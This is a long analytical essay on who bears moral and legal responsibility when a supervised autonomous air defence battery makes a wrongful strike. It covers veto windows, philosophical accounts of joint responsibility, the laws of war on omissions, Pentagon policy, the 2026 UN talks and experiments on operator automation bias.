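The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) also separates responsibility from blame, and he treats responsibility as joint rather than as something that passes from one person to another. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, a drone crew studies close-up video of him, a commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Each does his part because he believes that together they will achieve a shared end. Each is responsible for his own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the killing. A commander's authority does not by itself remove the responsibility of those who obey him.

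Miller thinks machines have no share of moral responsibility. A weapon can be causally responsible for a death, as a volcano can, and it can control other things, but it cannot recognise moral reasons or act on them. He would prohibit weapons that nobody can override once they are active. Where a consent-based weapon would work, he thinks armed forces ought to prefer it to an exception-based one, but he accepts that only exception-based weapons work in some kinds of combat.

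In all the exception-based weapons Miller discusses, the machine picks individual targets within limits that people set beforehand, such as only enemy combatants in a certain area. The commanders who decided to deploy the weapon are jointly responsible for that decision. Miller divides these weapons by whether anyone can make an informed decision to override them.

| Situation | What an override can achieve | Whom Miller holds responsible |
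|---|---|---|
| There is time to judge each target | The analyst, commander and operator have enough time and information to decide about every strike | The operator, perhaps jointly with the commander and others, for the use of force and its foreseeable consequences |
| Many attackers arrive at once | Nobody can judge each attacker, but a person can stop the whole process before it begins or at any time during it | The commanders who deploy the weapon, jointly, for good and bad outcomes; also the operator, and perhaps the commander, for failing to override the process "as required" |
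| A single attacker arrives too fast to assess | A person can physically press the button, but has no time for a reliable judgement | The commanders who deploy the weapon, jointly |

Miller's example of the massed attack is a squadron of crewed aircraft attacking a warship that has anti-aircraft weapons, with no civilians present. He thinks nobody has a moral duty to judge each aircraft separately. The operator must still stop the process when his instructions require it, and he is also responsible if he stops it when they require him to let it run. Miller admits that the machine might mistake an ally's aircraft for the enemy's, so commanders face a dilemma about whether to use such a weapon at all.

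His example of the lone attacker is a suicide pilot flying a massively destructive bomb to a city. Civilians are nearby, so someone ought to make an informed judgement before the weapon fires, but there is no time. If the weapon does not fire and the attacker is real, far more civilians will die. Miller thinks deployment could be justified here too, depending on what is at stake. He adds that commanders who can foresee either dilemma should plan for it, and that planning can turn the decision into a duty of their office. He regards this as a general way to close gaps in responsibility, because an institution can design its posts so that somebody has the job of answering for a particular outcome.

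An operator can face these situations with the same battery in one night. If a single alert gives him 15 seconds and he can use them well, he shares responsibility for the strike. On Miller's account, he would not have to judge each alert separately during a massed raid, so the six strikes he did not examine are not six failures of his. If the battery shot down two friendly aircraft early in the raid and he knew it, he might have to switch the whole system off.

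The words "as required" matter because Miller mentions standard operating procedures as one source of the requirement, and commanders and their staff usually write those procedures. If the procedures don't specify when the operator should stop the battery, he can hardly breach them, and the people who wrote them have limited his responsibility by leaving this out. He might still have a moral duty to stop it, since Miller doesn't think a soldier's responsibilities are limited to following orders. But a clear instruction, such as to suspend automatic fire after one confirmed mistake, would leave less room for argument afterwards.

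### Accepting responsibility beforehand

Miller holds commanders responsible because of what they decide. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, suggest that a person can also become responsible by agreeing to be. They were answering Robert Sparrow, who had argued that robots capable of choosing their own ends would leave nobody we could fairly punish. He reasoned that the robot could not suffer, and that it would be unfair to blame a programmer or officer for decisions he did not control. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such machines.

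Champagne and Tonkens propose a "blank check" in which a president or general, as a condition of holding office, publicly accepts blame for whatever the robots do in war before they are deployed. Front-line soldiers could also state whether they accept part of the responsibility. If nobody of sufficient rank is willing to sign, the robots should not be deployed. The signatory would also receive any praise, so in the battery's case that person would get credit for the roughly 946 missiles it fired on as well as blame for the 13 friendly aircraft.

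Champagne and Tonkens proposed that a person could sign to accept responsibility in advance, but they had in mind machines far more independent than an air defence battery. With existing weapons, they thought, people can already answer for what they programmed or activated. A signature could still be useful for exception-based control, because it would identify a responsible person before anyone knew which aircraft would be hit. *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot Harm* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2023) extends the proposal to anyone who activates an autonomous robot.

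Maximilian Kiener objects that nobody can fittingly blame a person who is not at fault, and that agreeing to be blamed does not create a fault. Champagne and Tonkens reply that the robot would not have acted if the person had not vouched for it, so he is not wholly detached from what followed. They think indirect fault that someone has accepted is enough, especially where no other fault exists. This seems right about liability to a penalty or a duty to resign, much as a ship's captain answers for his officers, but it is less convincing about blame. Suppose the commander signs, checks the flight plans with great care, and loses a friendly aircraft because of a defect that no test could have found. He must answer to the pilot's family because he signed, but he was not careless.

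Consent also has to be informed. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, develops this point by comparison with advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. She proposes that commanders write "advance control directives" for weapons that will act too fast, or too slowly, for people to follow. Commanders would work with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators, rehearse fast engagements in slowed-down simulations, and then record which missions and actions they authorised.

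Devitt's directive would include a description of the weapon, the expected terrain and weather, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, safety procedures, and the records the weapon must keep. It would also divide responsibility between the manufacturer, for the functions it designed, and the commander, for the behaviour he authorised. Subordinates near the weapon might have a duty to watch it and step in. Devitt suggests that, as a general rule, a higher commander should understand the directive for each autonomous capability under him and accept ultimate responsibility for deploying it.

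Devitt holds that a person is morally responsible only if he decides freely, knows the circumstances and is able to act. A commander who received only part of the relevant information would not have made a fully autonomous choice, whatever he signed. An operator can also fail to meet these conditions. Devitt says that soldiers are not responsible for a system's decisions if their role in it has shrunk and left them unable to understand or influence events. An operator whose only task is to veto strikes he cannot assess would fit that description.

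Devitt also reports much evidence that advance care directives do not achieve the results that matter to patients. Clinical conditions change quickly, and few conversations beforehand cover enough of the possibilities. War is at least as unpredictable. She thinks the comparison may still work because people can restrict a machine to a small set of authorised actions, and the machine will not change its mind. This favours a narrow directive for the battery, such as one that lets it fire without approval only at tracks above a certain speed, from one direction, during a two-hour raid.

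### Five seconds

*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a 2026 paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a legal minimum of five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the engagement. The rule would cover decisions about people or platforms, such as vehicles and aircraft, when time is not critical. Commanders could waive it for operational need. Systems that intercept incoming rockets, shells or missiles would be exempt because physics determines the time available.

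The figure comes partly from research on drivers who take back control of automated cars. Drivers with less than about three seconds cannot form even a minimal understanding of the situation, and their understanding improves with more time, up to about seven seconds. The upper limit comes from research on identifying friends and enemies in combat, where delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made identification markedly worse. Both analogies are loose. A driver looks up at a road he has seen before, while an air defence operator has to work out from a few numbers whether a track is a missile. The combat research concerned late position reports rather than time to think.

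The proposal would do little for the friendly pilot in the running example. The computer has classified his aircraft as a missile, and the exemption for incoming missiles would presumably follow that classification. The operator would then lose the guaranteed five seconds he needed to find the error. In a related concession, Americans for Responsible Innovation does not claim that a five-second minimum would have prevented an American Patriot battery from shooting down a British Tornado in 2003, when the operator had less than ten seconds.

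A minimum window could also affect who gets the blame. If an operator needs five seconds just to read a track, a five-second window leaves him no time to decide, yet a commander could point out that he had all the time the law requires. The group calls its figure a floor and expects commanders to allow longer where a mistake would be hard to reverse or many civilians are present. An inquiry should therefore ask how long the checks take as well as whether the window met the minimum.

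### Blame is not a fixed sum

A commander can become more to blame for a strike without the operator becoming any less so. The word "moves" suggests otherwise, as if blame were divided like damages. If a court awards £100,000 and makes the commander's side pay £70,000, the operator's side owes £30,000. But if two men together push a stranger off a bridge, neither is only half as guilty as a man who does it alone. Stark's attacker and malicious doctor can likewise both be fully to blame for the same death.

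The case of the jealous operator shows the same thing. If we learn that the commander activated the battery without checking for friendly aircraft, we think worse of the commander but no better of the operator, who recognised his rival and let him die. How people apportion blame in practice is a separate question, which psychologists have tested in experiments on delegation.

A commander's decisions can also reduce an operator's blame by giving him an excuse. If the commander assigns one man to watch four batteries, or the designer allows him two seconds to respond, the operator has less opportunity to prevent a wrongful strike. We blame him less because he could do less, even if the commander acted reasonably. In the calculation, the operator deserves little blame for the six unexamined strikes whether or not anybody else deserves any. Exception-based control can therefore reduce an operator's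 blame without increasing anyone else's.

This also limits what a commander can achieve by accepting responsibility. He can promise to answer for the battery and that his subordinates will not be punished for honest mistakes, but accepting blame in advance does not absolve an operator who knowingly fails to abort a strike. Military law's rules on when commanders answer for their subordinates' crimes do not absolve the subordinates either.

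### The last clear chance

An older legal rule supports placing most of the responsibility on the operator instead, because he acted last. Under the traditional common law, someone whose own carelessness had contributed to his injury could recover nothing from the other careless party. Courts softened this with the rule of last clear chance, which let him recover if the other party had the last clear opportunity to avoid the accident. Lawyers usually trace the rule to *Davies v Mann* (1842), an English case in which a wagon going too fast killed a donkey that had been left on a public road with its forefeet tied. The wagon's owner had to pay the donkey's owner because the driver could have avoided the animal by taking ordinary care.

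By analogy, the commander left a danger in the road and the operator could still have steered around it. But the rule settled disputes in which one careless party claimed damages from another. The pilot has not been careless and has no reason to excuse either the commander or the operator. Most American states also gave up the rule when their courts began dividing damages by each party's fault.

The idea behind the rule still has some force, since it is natural to ask more of a person who can see a particular danger than of one who knew only that such dangers arise. The operator who recognises the friendly aircraft knows something that the commander could not have known an hour earlier. But the operator must have a clear chance to prevent the harm. A wagon driver can see a donkey in the road, while an operator facing four alerts at once may not know which of them, if any, is a mistake. The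 rule would therefore make the operator responsible in roughly the cases where Miller thinks an operator could make an informed override, and it would not apply to the six unexamined strikes. Even where it does apply, the commander may still be responsible for creating the danger.

### Designers and the problem of many hands

The case for blaming designers is weaker than the case for blaming commanders in one respect. An engineer may have set the 15-second window ten years before the strike, for another airfield and another kind of missile. If a free and informed later act breaks the chain, the commander's decision to activate the battery may break it. The argument for moving responsibility from the operator back to the commander would then not extend to the designers. Champagne and Tonkens note that the American military certifies equipment as fit for service, which makes the operator, not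 the manufacturer, responsible for its use.

How much responsibility the commander bears depends on what the designers told him. Suppose they reported that the computer misidentifies 2 per cent of alerts, but knew that the figure rises to 20 per cent when friendly aircraft fly in close formation. The commander thinks he is accepting the loss of one friendly aircraft for every 49 missiles stopped by default, when in close formation the ratio is one for every four. Because his decision is uninformed, much of the responsibility returns to the designers. They are responsible even though they cannot know which pilot will die, just as a manufacturer who sells cars with bad brakes is responsible without knowing who will be killed. Miller would also give a share of the responsibility to designers who knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable.

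Designers bear less blame when they had no real choice. If a missile appears 20 seconds from the airfield and an interceptor needs 5 seconds to reach it, designers cannot give the operator a 30-second window. They can still decide what the operator sees first, or tell buyers that the window is too short for a person to check anything. A manufacturer who advertises a two-second window as human control misleads the commander and the public.

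Spreading responsibility over all these people also lets them blame one another. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (2024) describes each person and decision leading to a use of force as a place where accountability can apply or fail. The Just Security essay likewise describes control as spread over designers, commanders and operators, and says that none of them bears all the responsibility. After a wrongful strike, some of them can offer excuses that may each be partly true. The engineer can say that he relied on the testers, the testers that they relied on the commander to choose suitable conditions, and the commander that he relied on the operator to abort.

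Miller replies that joint responsibility is not divided into small portions, because each participant answers for the outcome along with the others. He also thinks there could be grounds for holding a military unit or other institution criminally liable when many small contributions led to a terrible result, with heavier penalties for commanders than for subordinates. Joint responsibility fits a drone crew well, because its members share an aim and depend on each other. It is harder to apply to an engineer who left the company years ago and never heard of the airfield. Having one person accept responsibility in advance avoids that difficulty, but that person may turn out to have done nothing wrong.

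Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, argues that an accountability gap for autonomous weapons is a concern only if it is larger than the existing gap for human soldiers, who are not criminals when they kill the wrong person by accident. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies that nobody should accept the existing gap as inevitable, and that the two gaps cannot be cleanly compared. In a rough comparison of the two modes using the invented figures, if the operator's misjudgements are honest, consent-based control leaves seven wrongful strikes with nobody to blame. Exception-based control leaves thirteen, unless the commander had too little reason to choose that mode or the designers had misled him about the risk.

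## What the laws of war say about an attack that nobody stopped

Whether anyone deserves moral blame for a wrongful strike does not settle whether the strike broke the law or was a crime. States adopted the main treaty on how armies may attack, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, in June 1977. The Phalanx gun, the best-known exception-based weapon, entered production a year later, according to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026). The treaty has no rule about veto windows, so lawyers have to work out how its general rules apply to them.

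The rules on attacks protect civilians, not an army's own pilots, so shooting down a friendly military aircraft is normally a matter for the army's own discipline. Suppose instead that the battery in the example mistook an airliner for a missile. The treaty's drafters were thinking mainly of civilians on the ground, but customary law requires similar care towards civilian aircraft.

### The duty to call off an attack

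Article 57 of the Protocol contains two duties that bear on the operator. The first requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The second, in Article 57(2)(b), is a duty to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, or that the attack would cause civilian harm out of proportion to its military advantage.

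The drafters did not specify who has the duty to cancel the attack. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reports that lawyers have read this duty as binding individuals, including those who carry out an attack that someone else planned. She acknowledges the possible objection that monitoring an attack is different from carrying it out. But only the operator has an abort button, so if the duty did not bind him, nobody bound by it could cancel the attack during the 15 seconds.

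An operator who presses approve in consent-based mode decides on an attack, so he has to verify the target first. If the operator in exception-based mode only supervises somebody else's attack, he has to act once a mistake becomes apparent. If the evidence leaves a 10 per cent chance that the track is an airliner, and a quick radio call would settle the matter, an operator who approves without calling has not done everything feasible to verify the target. An operator who lets the countdown run may have broken no rule, because a 10 per cent chance hardly makes it apparent that the target is civilian. A similar distinction would follow from the doctrine of doing and allowing.

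The treaty does not define "apparent". It could mean apparent to the operator or to an attentive person in his seat. An operator who recognises the airliner and does nothing breaks the rule on either reading. One who studies the track and honestly mistakes it for a missile breaks it only on the second reading, and only if the evidence was plain. One who never looked at the alert does not break it on the first reading, even if the airliner's identification code was on his screen. On the second reading, he does not break it if he had four alerts in 15 seconds, which left less than four seconds for each, but he does if he was playing cards.

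Under the first reading, an army could avoid the duty by giving its operators too little time to notice anything. Two other rules limit this. Article 57 begins with a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians, which a commander might breach by assigning one man to four batteries, even if that man did nothing wrong. In the Red Cross's study of customary law, the duty to cancel also falls on each party to the conflict, which must do everything feasible. Very little is feasible for an operator in 15 seconds, but the army had years to decide how many operators to train and what their screens would display.

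According to Bo, there is some agreement among experts and states that the law requires a person to supervise these weapons and be able to intervene, at least where the surroundings are changeable and unpredictable. She adds that the weapons' speed and scale make it hard to see how this would work in practice.

### Activation or launch

The operator's duties therefore depend on when somebody decides upon the attack. Suppose the commander activates the battery at two o'clock and the alert appears at three. If the commander decided upon the attack at two, he had to verify the target, and we should judge him by what he knew then. If nobody decided until three, only the operator could have made the decision.

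Sari reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) suggests the first answer, that people must finish verification before they activate the weapon. He argues that this is impossible when the weapon chooses its own targets from a category, because the duty to verify applies to the actual person or object under attack and so cannot be met until somebody or something has identified it. He divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the object is a lawful target, and picking out the individual object.

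At two o'clock, the commander can settle that incoming missiles are lawful targets, and he can rely on tests of how well the radar works. But he cannot verify that a track is a missile, because there is no track yet. That check has to happen during the veto window. The operator doesn't necessarily have to do it, since Sari allows that people and machines may share the work. But under the American military's law of war manual, the rules on attacks bind people, not weapons. If the computer picks out the object, some person still has to answer for whether the army did everything feasible to check it.

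Sari also points out that judgements about proportionality have to come after verification. If debris from an interception would fall on a town, nobody can weigh that harm against the value of destroying the track without knowing what the track is. A 2021 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which he cites, left open how long such a judgement remains valid after activation. A check of flight plans, for example, may be out of date two hours later.

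Criminal lawyers have approached the same question by asking who carries out the attack. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, argues that it is whoever employs the weapon, even though an algorithm selects the target, and even if a malfunction sends the weapon after civilians. Similarly, a soldier whose shell veers off course has still made an attack. In her view, the weapon's user can be either the operator or the commander who decides to use it. For the battery, this most naturally means the person who activated it. It is less clear whether an operator who inherits the mode at the change of watch "employs" the battery merely by leaving it on.

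Gaeta notes that a crime of "directing" an attack seems to cover every step of the decision, whereas a crime of "launching" or "making" one seems to cover only the actual use of force. Activation at two o'clock could therefore be part of directing an attack, but the launch doesn't happen until the interceptor leaves at three.

These questions matter much less for the state. Article 91 of the Protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of members of its armed forces, and under the general rules on state responsibility an omission counts as well as an act. The state is therefore responsible for the airliner whether its operator wrongly approved the strike or unlawfully failed to abort it. Gaeta defends this view against the lawyer Bérénice Boutin, who thinks one must first find a person whose conduct caused the breach. According to Gaeta, Boutin holds that where an operator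 can only override the weapon, the conduct that matters is that of the political and military leaders who authorised its use. But Boutin says much the same about operators who act on a computer's recommendations, because they can hardly decide otherwise. Her account therefore moves responsibility from both of the battery's operators to those leaders, unless the operator who approves has genuine control.

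### Omissions as crimes

Breaking Article 57 does not by itself make an operator a war criminal. Bo explains that neither the Protocol nor the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to neglect precautions. A prosecutor would have to charge the operator with an unlawful attack, and both treaties define these crimes with active verbs such as "making", "launching" and "directing". Pressing approve fits these verbs, but failing to press abort fits them only if an omission can count as an act.

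Article 86 of the Protocol helps the prosecutor. It obliges states to repress grave breaches, the most serious violations, that result "from a failure to act when under a duty to do so". Bo reads this as allowing acts and omissions to count equally, which comes close to the view that failing to abort is as bad as approving. But the rule covers only people who had a duty to act, so an electrician who watched the countdown would commit no grave breach. Even the operator's liability depends on whether his country's law, or its way of applying treaties, lets a court use the rule. The United States has never ratified the Protocol.

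The Rome Statute has no equivalent clause. Its drafters considered a general provision on omissions but deleted it, and Bo reports that scholars disagree about what follows from this. The states may have rejected the idea, or they may only have failed to agree on the wording.

Even with such a clause, there would be a second obstacle. Commission by omission means committing a crime by failing to prevent a result that one had a duty to prevent, and the doctrine seems to apply only to crimes defined by a result. A grave breach under the Protocol requires death or serious injury. Most of the Rome Statute's attack crimes do not, and Corn (2024), in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability*, describes this as the usual pattern for such crimes. If an operator knowingly approves a strike on an airliner and the interceptor misses, he can still be guilty of directing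 an attack against civilians. If he instead knowingly lets the countdown run and the interceptor misses, it's hard to say what result he failed to prevent.

Bo's *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023) asks whether the weapon's user had a legal duty to stop the attack and the capacity to do so. Bo finds the duty in the rules on precautions, which, like the attack crimes, exist to protect civilians. Capacity depends on control, meaning the ability to supervise the weapon, intervene and halt it. An operator with a two-second window or a broken abort button lacks that control, and so commits no crime by omission. Bo concludes that in some cases nobody would be accountable without such control, and she proposes a new treaty obligation to guarantee it. Until then, an engineer who shortens the veto window may also be removing the operator's criminal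 liability for failing to stop an attack.

The gap in the Rome Statute could affect many cases. In the Asser Institute's *Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons and international criminal law*, Bo argues that failures to stop supervised weapons will be among the most common ways these weapons break the rules protecting civilians.

### A gatekeeper and a smouldering mattress

National laws have dealt with omissions for much longer. Many criminal codes contain an equivalence clause, which treats an omission as equivalent to an act if the person had a duty to prevent the harm. Under section 13 of the German Criminal Code, someone who fails to avert a harmful result is liable if he was legally responsible for preventing it and his omission is equivalent to an act. The court may impose a lighter sentence than for an act. German law therefore allows a position between the first two moral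 views, in which failing to abort a strike can be the same crime as approving it but deserve less punishment.

English law has no general clause on omissions, but its courts recognise particular duties to act. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and went back to sleep in another room. The House of Lords upheld his arson conviction because he had created the danger, though by accident, and did nothing about it once he knew. The operator who switched the battery to exception-based mode is in a similar position when he recognises the airliner. The operator's good reasons for switching the mode on would not matter, because Miller's conviction did not depend on his having been wrong to smoke.

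An operator who takes over at the change of watch did not create the danger, but his post gives him a duty. In *R v Pittwood* (1902), a gatekeeper at a level crossing went to lunch and left the gate open, and a train killed a man crossing with a cart. The court convicted the gatekeeper of manslaughter because his employer paid him to keep the gate shut. The case also covers an operator who never examines the alert because he has left his post. That operator would be guilty of manslaughter only if his negligence was gross, and an operator who missed the alert because he was busy with others would not be guilty.

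A car on autopilot resembles an exception-based weapon, since it keeps going unless the driver intervenes. Gaeta describes the American prosecution of a Tesla driver whose car ran a red light on Autopilot near Los Angeles in 2019 and killed two people in another car. The court convicted him and gave him probation. In her view, the automation seems not to have affected his criminal responsibility, because he still had to stay vigilant. But he had the whole journey to watch the road and chose to use Autopilot himself.

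### What the operator must have known

Someone who kills civilians in war by mistake usually commits no war crime, because these crimes require a certain state of mind. The Protocol requires that a grave breach be committed "wilfully", and the Rome Statute requires that an attack be directed "intentionally". The table applies Bo's account of these terms to an operator who fails to abort, on the assumption that an omission can count as an attack.

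| Operator's state of mind | Protocol ("wilfully") | Rome Statute ("intentionally") |
|---|---|---|
| He wants the airliner destroyed | Covered | Covered |
| He is practically certain that it is an airliner | Covered | Covered |
| He sees a real risk that it is an airliner and lets the battery fire anyway | Covered, if "wilfully" includes recklessness | Recklessness excluded; disputed if he accepted that civilians might die |
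| He carelessly fails to notice any risk | Not covered | Not covered |

The same table would apply to an operator who approves strikes. An honest operator who mistakes the airliner for a missile is innocent of a war crime in either mode, so international criminal law would treat the seven mistaken strikes in the earlier calculation the same way whichever mode the commander chose. An operator who never examined an alert usually belongs in the last row, because he had no thoughts about that track. If he ignored the alert knowing that the track might well be an airliner, he could belong in the third row.

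Courts disagree on how much the attacker must know. Gaeta cites the Yugoslavia tribunal's judgment in *Galić* (2003), which held it was enough that the attacker "should have been aware" that his victims were civilians. The rules of the International Criminal Court require intent as to the victims' civilian status as well.

The difficulty arises even before anyone switches to exception-based mode. Bo's earlier article, *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), dealt with semi-autonomous weapons and computers that help people choose targets. According to the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, she found that even the weaker forms of intent would often be absent when people and machines work together, because automation changes the conditions in which people think. For example, an operator who trusts the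 computer may never consider that a track could be an airliner, and so cannot have accepted that risk.

If all 20 misidentified aircraft in the calculation were airliners, an operator facing one alert would think it 2 per cent likely to be an airliner. The commander, if he knew the figures, could expect about 13 wrongful strikes over the whole period. If each of the 1,000 alerts carried an independent 1.3 per cent chance of a wrongful strike, the chance of none would be about one in half a million. He would be practically certain that the battery would shoot down an airliner at some point, but this can hardly be enough to make him a war criminal. The crime is directing an attack against civilians, and he directed the battery against missiles, knowing that it sometimes errs.

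A commander who activates the battery beneath a busy air route and sets no limits on it has a weaker defence. His attacks might be indiscriminate, in this case because he has not directed them at a specific military objective. Neither treaty generally makes indiscriminate attacks a separate crime. Bo notes that the Yugoslavia tribunal and the International Criminal Court, in *Ntaganda*, have treated them as attacks on civilians. Gaeta doubts that the Court can do so where the attacker did not intend to hit civilians, except when the expected civilian harm was disproportionate and the war was between states.

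### Commanders and Article 28

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, punish or report them. This rule expressly covers omissions and appears to support the view that responsibility moves to commanders, but it applies only to superiors. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, also argues against lawyers who would extend it to weapons by treating them as subordinates.

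Spadaro's main objection is that Article 28 requires a subordinate who has committed a crime. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias have suggested that an autonomous weapon could fill that role, since commanders can direct it, restrict it and withdraw it from the battlefield. They think it is enough that the weapon carries out the physical part of the crime. Spadaro replies that commanders do these things with every weapon. A commander cannot punish a machine or hand it over to prosecutors, so he could never perform duties that are essential to the rule.

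That leaves the human operator as the subordinate. On Spadaro's account, it would be unfair to blame the operator if he could not have intervened, and he may also lack the state of mind the crime requires. In that case, the operator committed no crime in the six strikes that no one examined, so the commander is not liable for them under Article 28. The commander could be guilty only through his own decision to activate the battery, if he had the necessary intent.

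The uncertainty about omissions also affects the commander. Suppose an operator recognises the airliner and wants it destroyed, and the commander finds out the next day and covers it up. In consent-based mode, the operator committed a war crime by approving the strike, so the commander is liable for failing to punish or report it. In exception-based mode, the operator only let the battery fire. If the Court decided that an omission cannot be an attack, the commander would have no crime to report, and his choice of mode would protect him as well as the operator.

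In *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) propose adapting the rules on command responsibility and on accomplices to crimes that involve AI. A reform of Article 28 would have to define what the commander did wrong without relying on a guilty subordinate, for instance that he activated a weapon without a competent person to watch it. Spadaro thinks even the present rule helps to work out what commanders should do to prevent war crimes when their forces use such weapons.

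### The Pentagon's directive

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires anyone who authorises, directs the use of or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to do so with appropriate care and to follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. It doesn't set a lower standard for an operator who only supervises. It also requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and to provide displays that trained operators can readily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

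The directive's definition of a supervised weapon includes the operator's ability to abort, but the directive has no rule about when he must use it. An army lawyer who wanted to discipline an operator for letting a countdown run would have to rely on the general duty of care, the operator's orders or the rules of engagement. American military law also punishes dereliction of duty, including through neglect, so an operator who failed to watch his screen can be punished even if he meant no harm.

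Some supervised defences are exempt from review by senior officials, and the exemption also covers systems that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The duty of care still applies, but the exempt weapons include those built to defend against massed attacks, when operators have the least time to examine each alert. The exemption depends on what a weapon is designed to hit, regardless of how likely it is to mistake an airliner for a missile.

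These rules may already be out of date. The last version of the directive known to be in force dates from January 2023, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon issued the update that was due by early September under the presidential memorandum of June 2026. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the memorandum also requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year.

### Geneva, November 2026

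States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. A new protocol could guarantee operators the ability to intervene, as Bo proposes. But the treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal.

The Convention's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a binding rule on human control or on an operator's ability to stop an attack. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Before the conference, the group had reached consensus on elements of such an instrument, but not on its legal status.

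The group's working definition would probably cover the battery in exception-based mode. Sari quotes a June 2026 draft that describes weapons able to "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operating the system". Under this wording, as under the Pentagon's, a weapon can be autonomous even if its operator can veto an attack, though an instrument could still set different rules for weapons that allow a veto.

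Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. A proposal by Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama to open formal treaty negotiations also failed. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible.

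The ICRC regretted the result and noted that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called the month before for negotiations on an instrument. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. A battery that fires only at what it classifies as missiles would presumably be restricted rather than banned, if its behaviour were predictable enough. The restrictions would then determine whether its operator was entitled to a minimum veto window, or had an express duty to use it.

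## Experiments on operators who veto and on people who judge them

A guaranteed veto window would help pilots and passengers only if operators used it well. Engineers and psychologists have studied how people behave at simulated consoles, and a few experiments compared consent-based with exception-based control. In other experiments, people judged someone who had caused harm or failed to prevent it. Their judgments help predict whom the public would blame for a wrongful strike.

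### Approving and vetoing at simulated consoles

In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper had people supervise up to four simulated drones by controlling them by hand, approving the computer's proposals, or letting the computer go ahead unless they objected. Approval led to the best performance and the best situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. But according to Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Ruff's group found no such difference in a second study two years later. They add that neither study separated the automation of flying and navigation from that of the mission itself, so it is hard to say what caused the effects.

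Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, describe an experiment in which the automation of flying and navigation was the same for everyone and only the help with the mission varied. Twelve people, chosen for their experience with drones, the military or flying, each supervised four simulated drones that had to destroy a list of targets on a tight timetable. Three people used each of four versions of the display. In three versions, the operators armed and fired the weapons themselves, with the timetable shown as a table of text, as a coloured timeline, or as a timeline with warnings of busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them. In the fourth, the computer armed and fired whenever the rules allowed, and the operator had up to 30 seconds beforehand to veto each step.

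Each person worked through two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected events and one with thirteen. Sometimes the operator received a message, with an alert sound, that a target was no longer on the list. If the drone hit that target anyway, the experimenters counted a wrongful strike. There were eight, seven of them in the busier session. The groups with the veto and with the plain table of text made more of these errors than the other two groups.

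Cummings and Mitchell took this as a sign of automation bias among the operators with the veto, and the summary by Mitchell and colleagues states that exception-based control had more of these catastrophic errors. Their own statistical test does not support this. It gave a p-value of 0.878 for the differences between the four versions, so chance alone would produce differences at least that large 88 per cent of the time. Each version offered only about 15 chances to hit a cancelled target. If operators really let 65 per cent of such targets be hit in exception-based mode and 35 per cent in consent-based mode, the proportions implied by the earlier calculation of 1,000 alerts, an experimenter would need about 40 chances in each mode to have a four-in-five probability of detecting the difference.

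The experiment also had no version in which the computer proposed each shot for the operator to approve. Cummings and Mitchell treat the display with suggestions as the closest to consent-based control, but it suggested changes to the timetable, not shots. The operators who used it had the worst scores in the busy session because they kept asking for more time at their targets, so we can learn little from their scores about how well people approve strikes.

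The operators with the veto did well in other respects. In the busy session they had the highest overall scores, although the difference was statistically significant only against the group that received suggestions. Their drones spent less time waiting for attention, and they understood the current situation better, though they were no better at predicting what would happen next. But they answered questions on the screen about as slowly as the group with the plain table. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that keeping track of what the computer was doing took mental effort. Exception-based control may therefore free less of an operator's attention than a commander expects.

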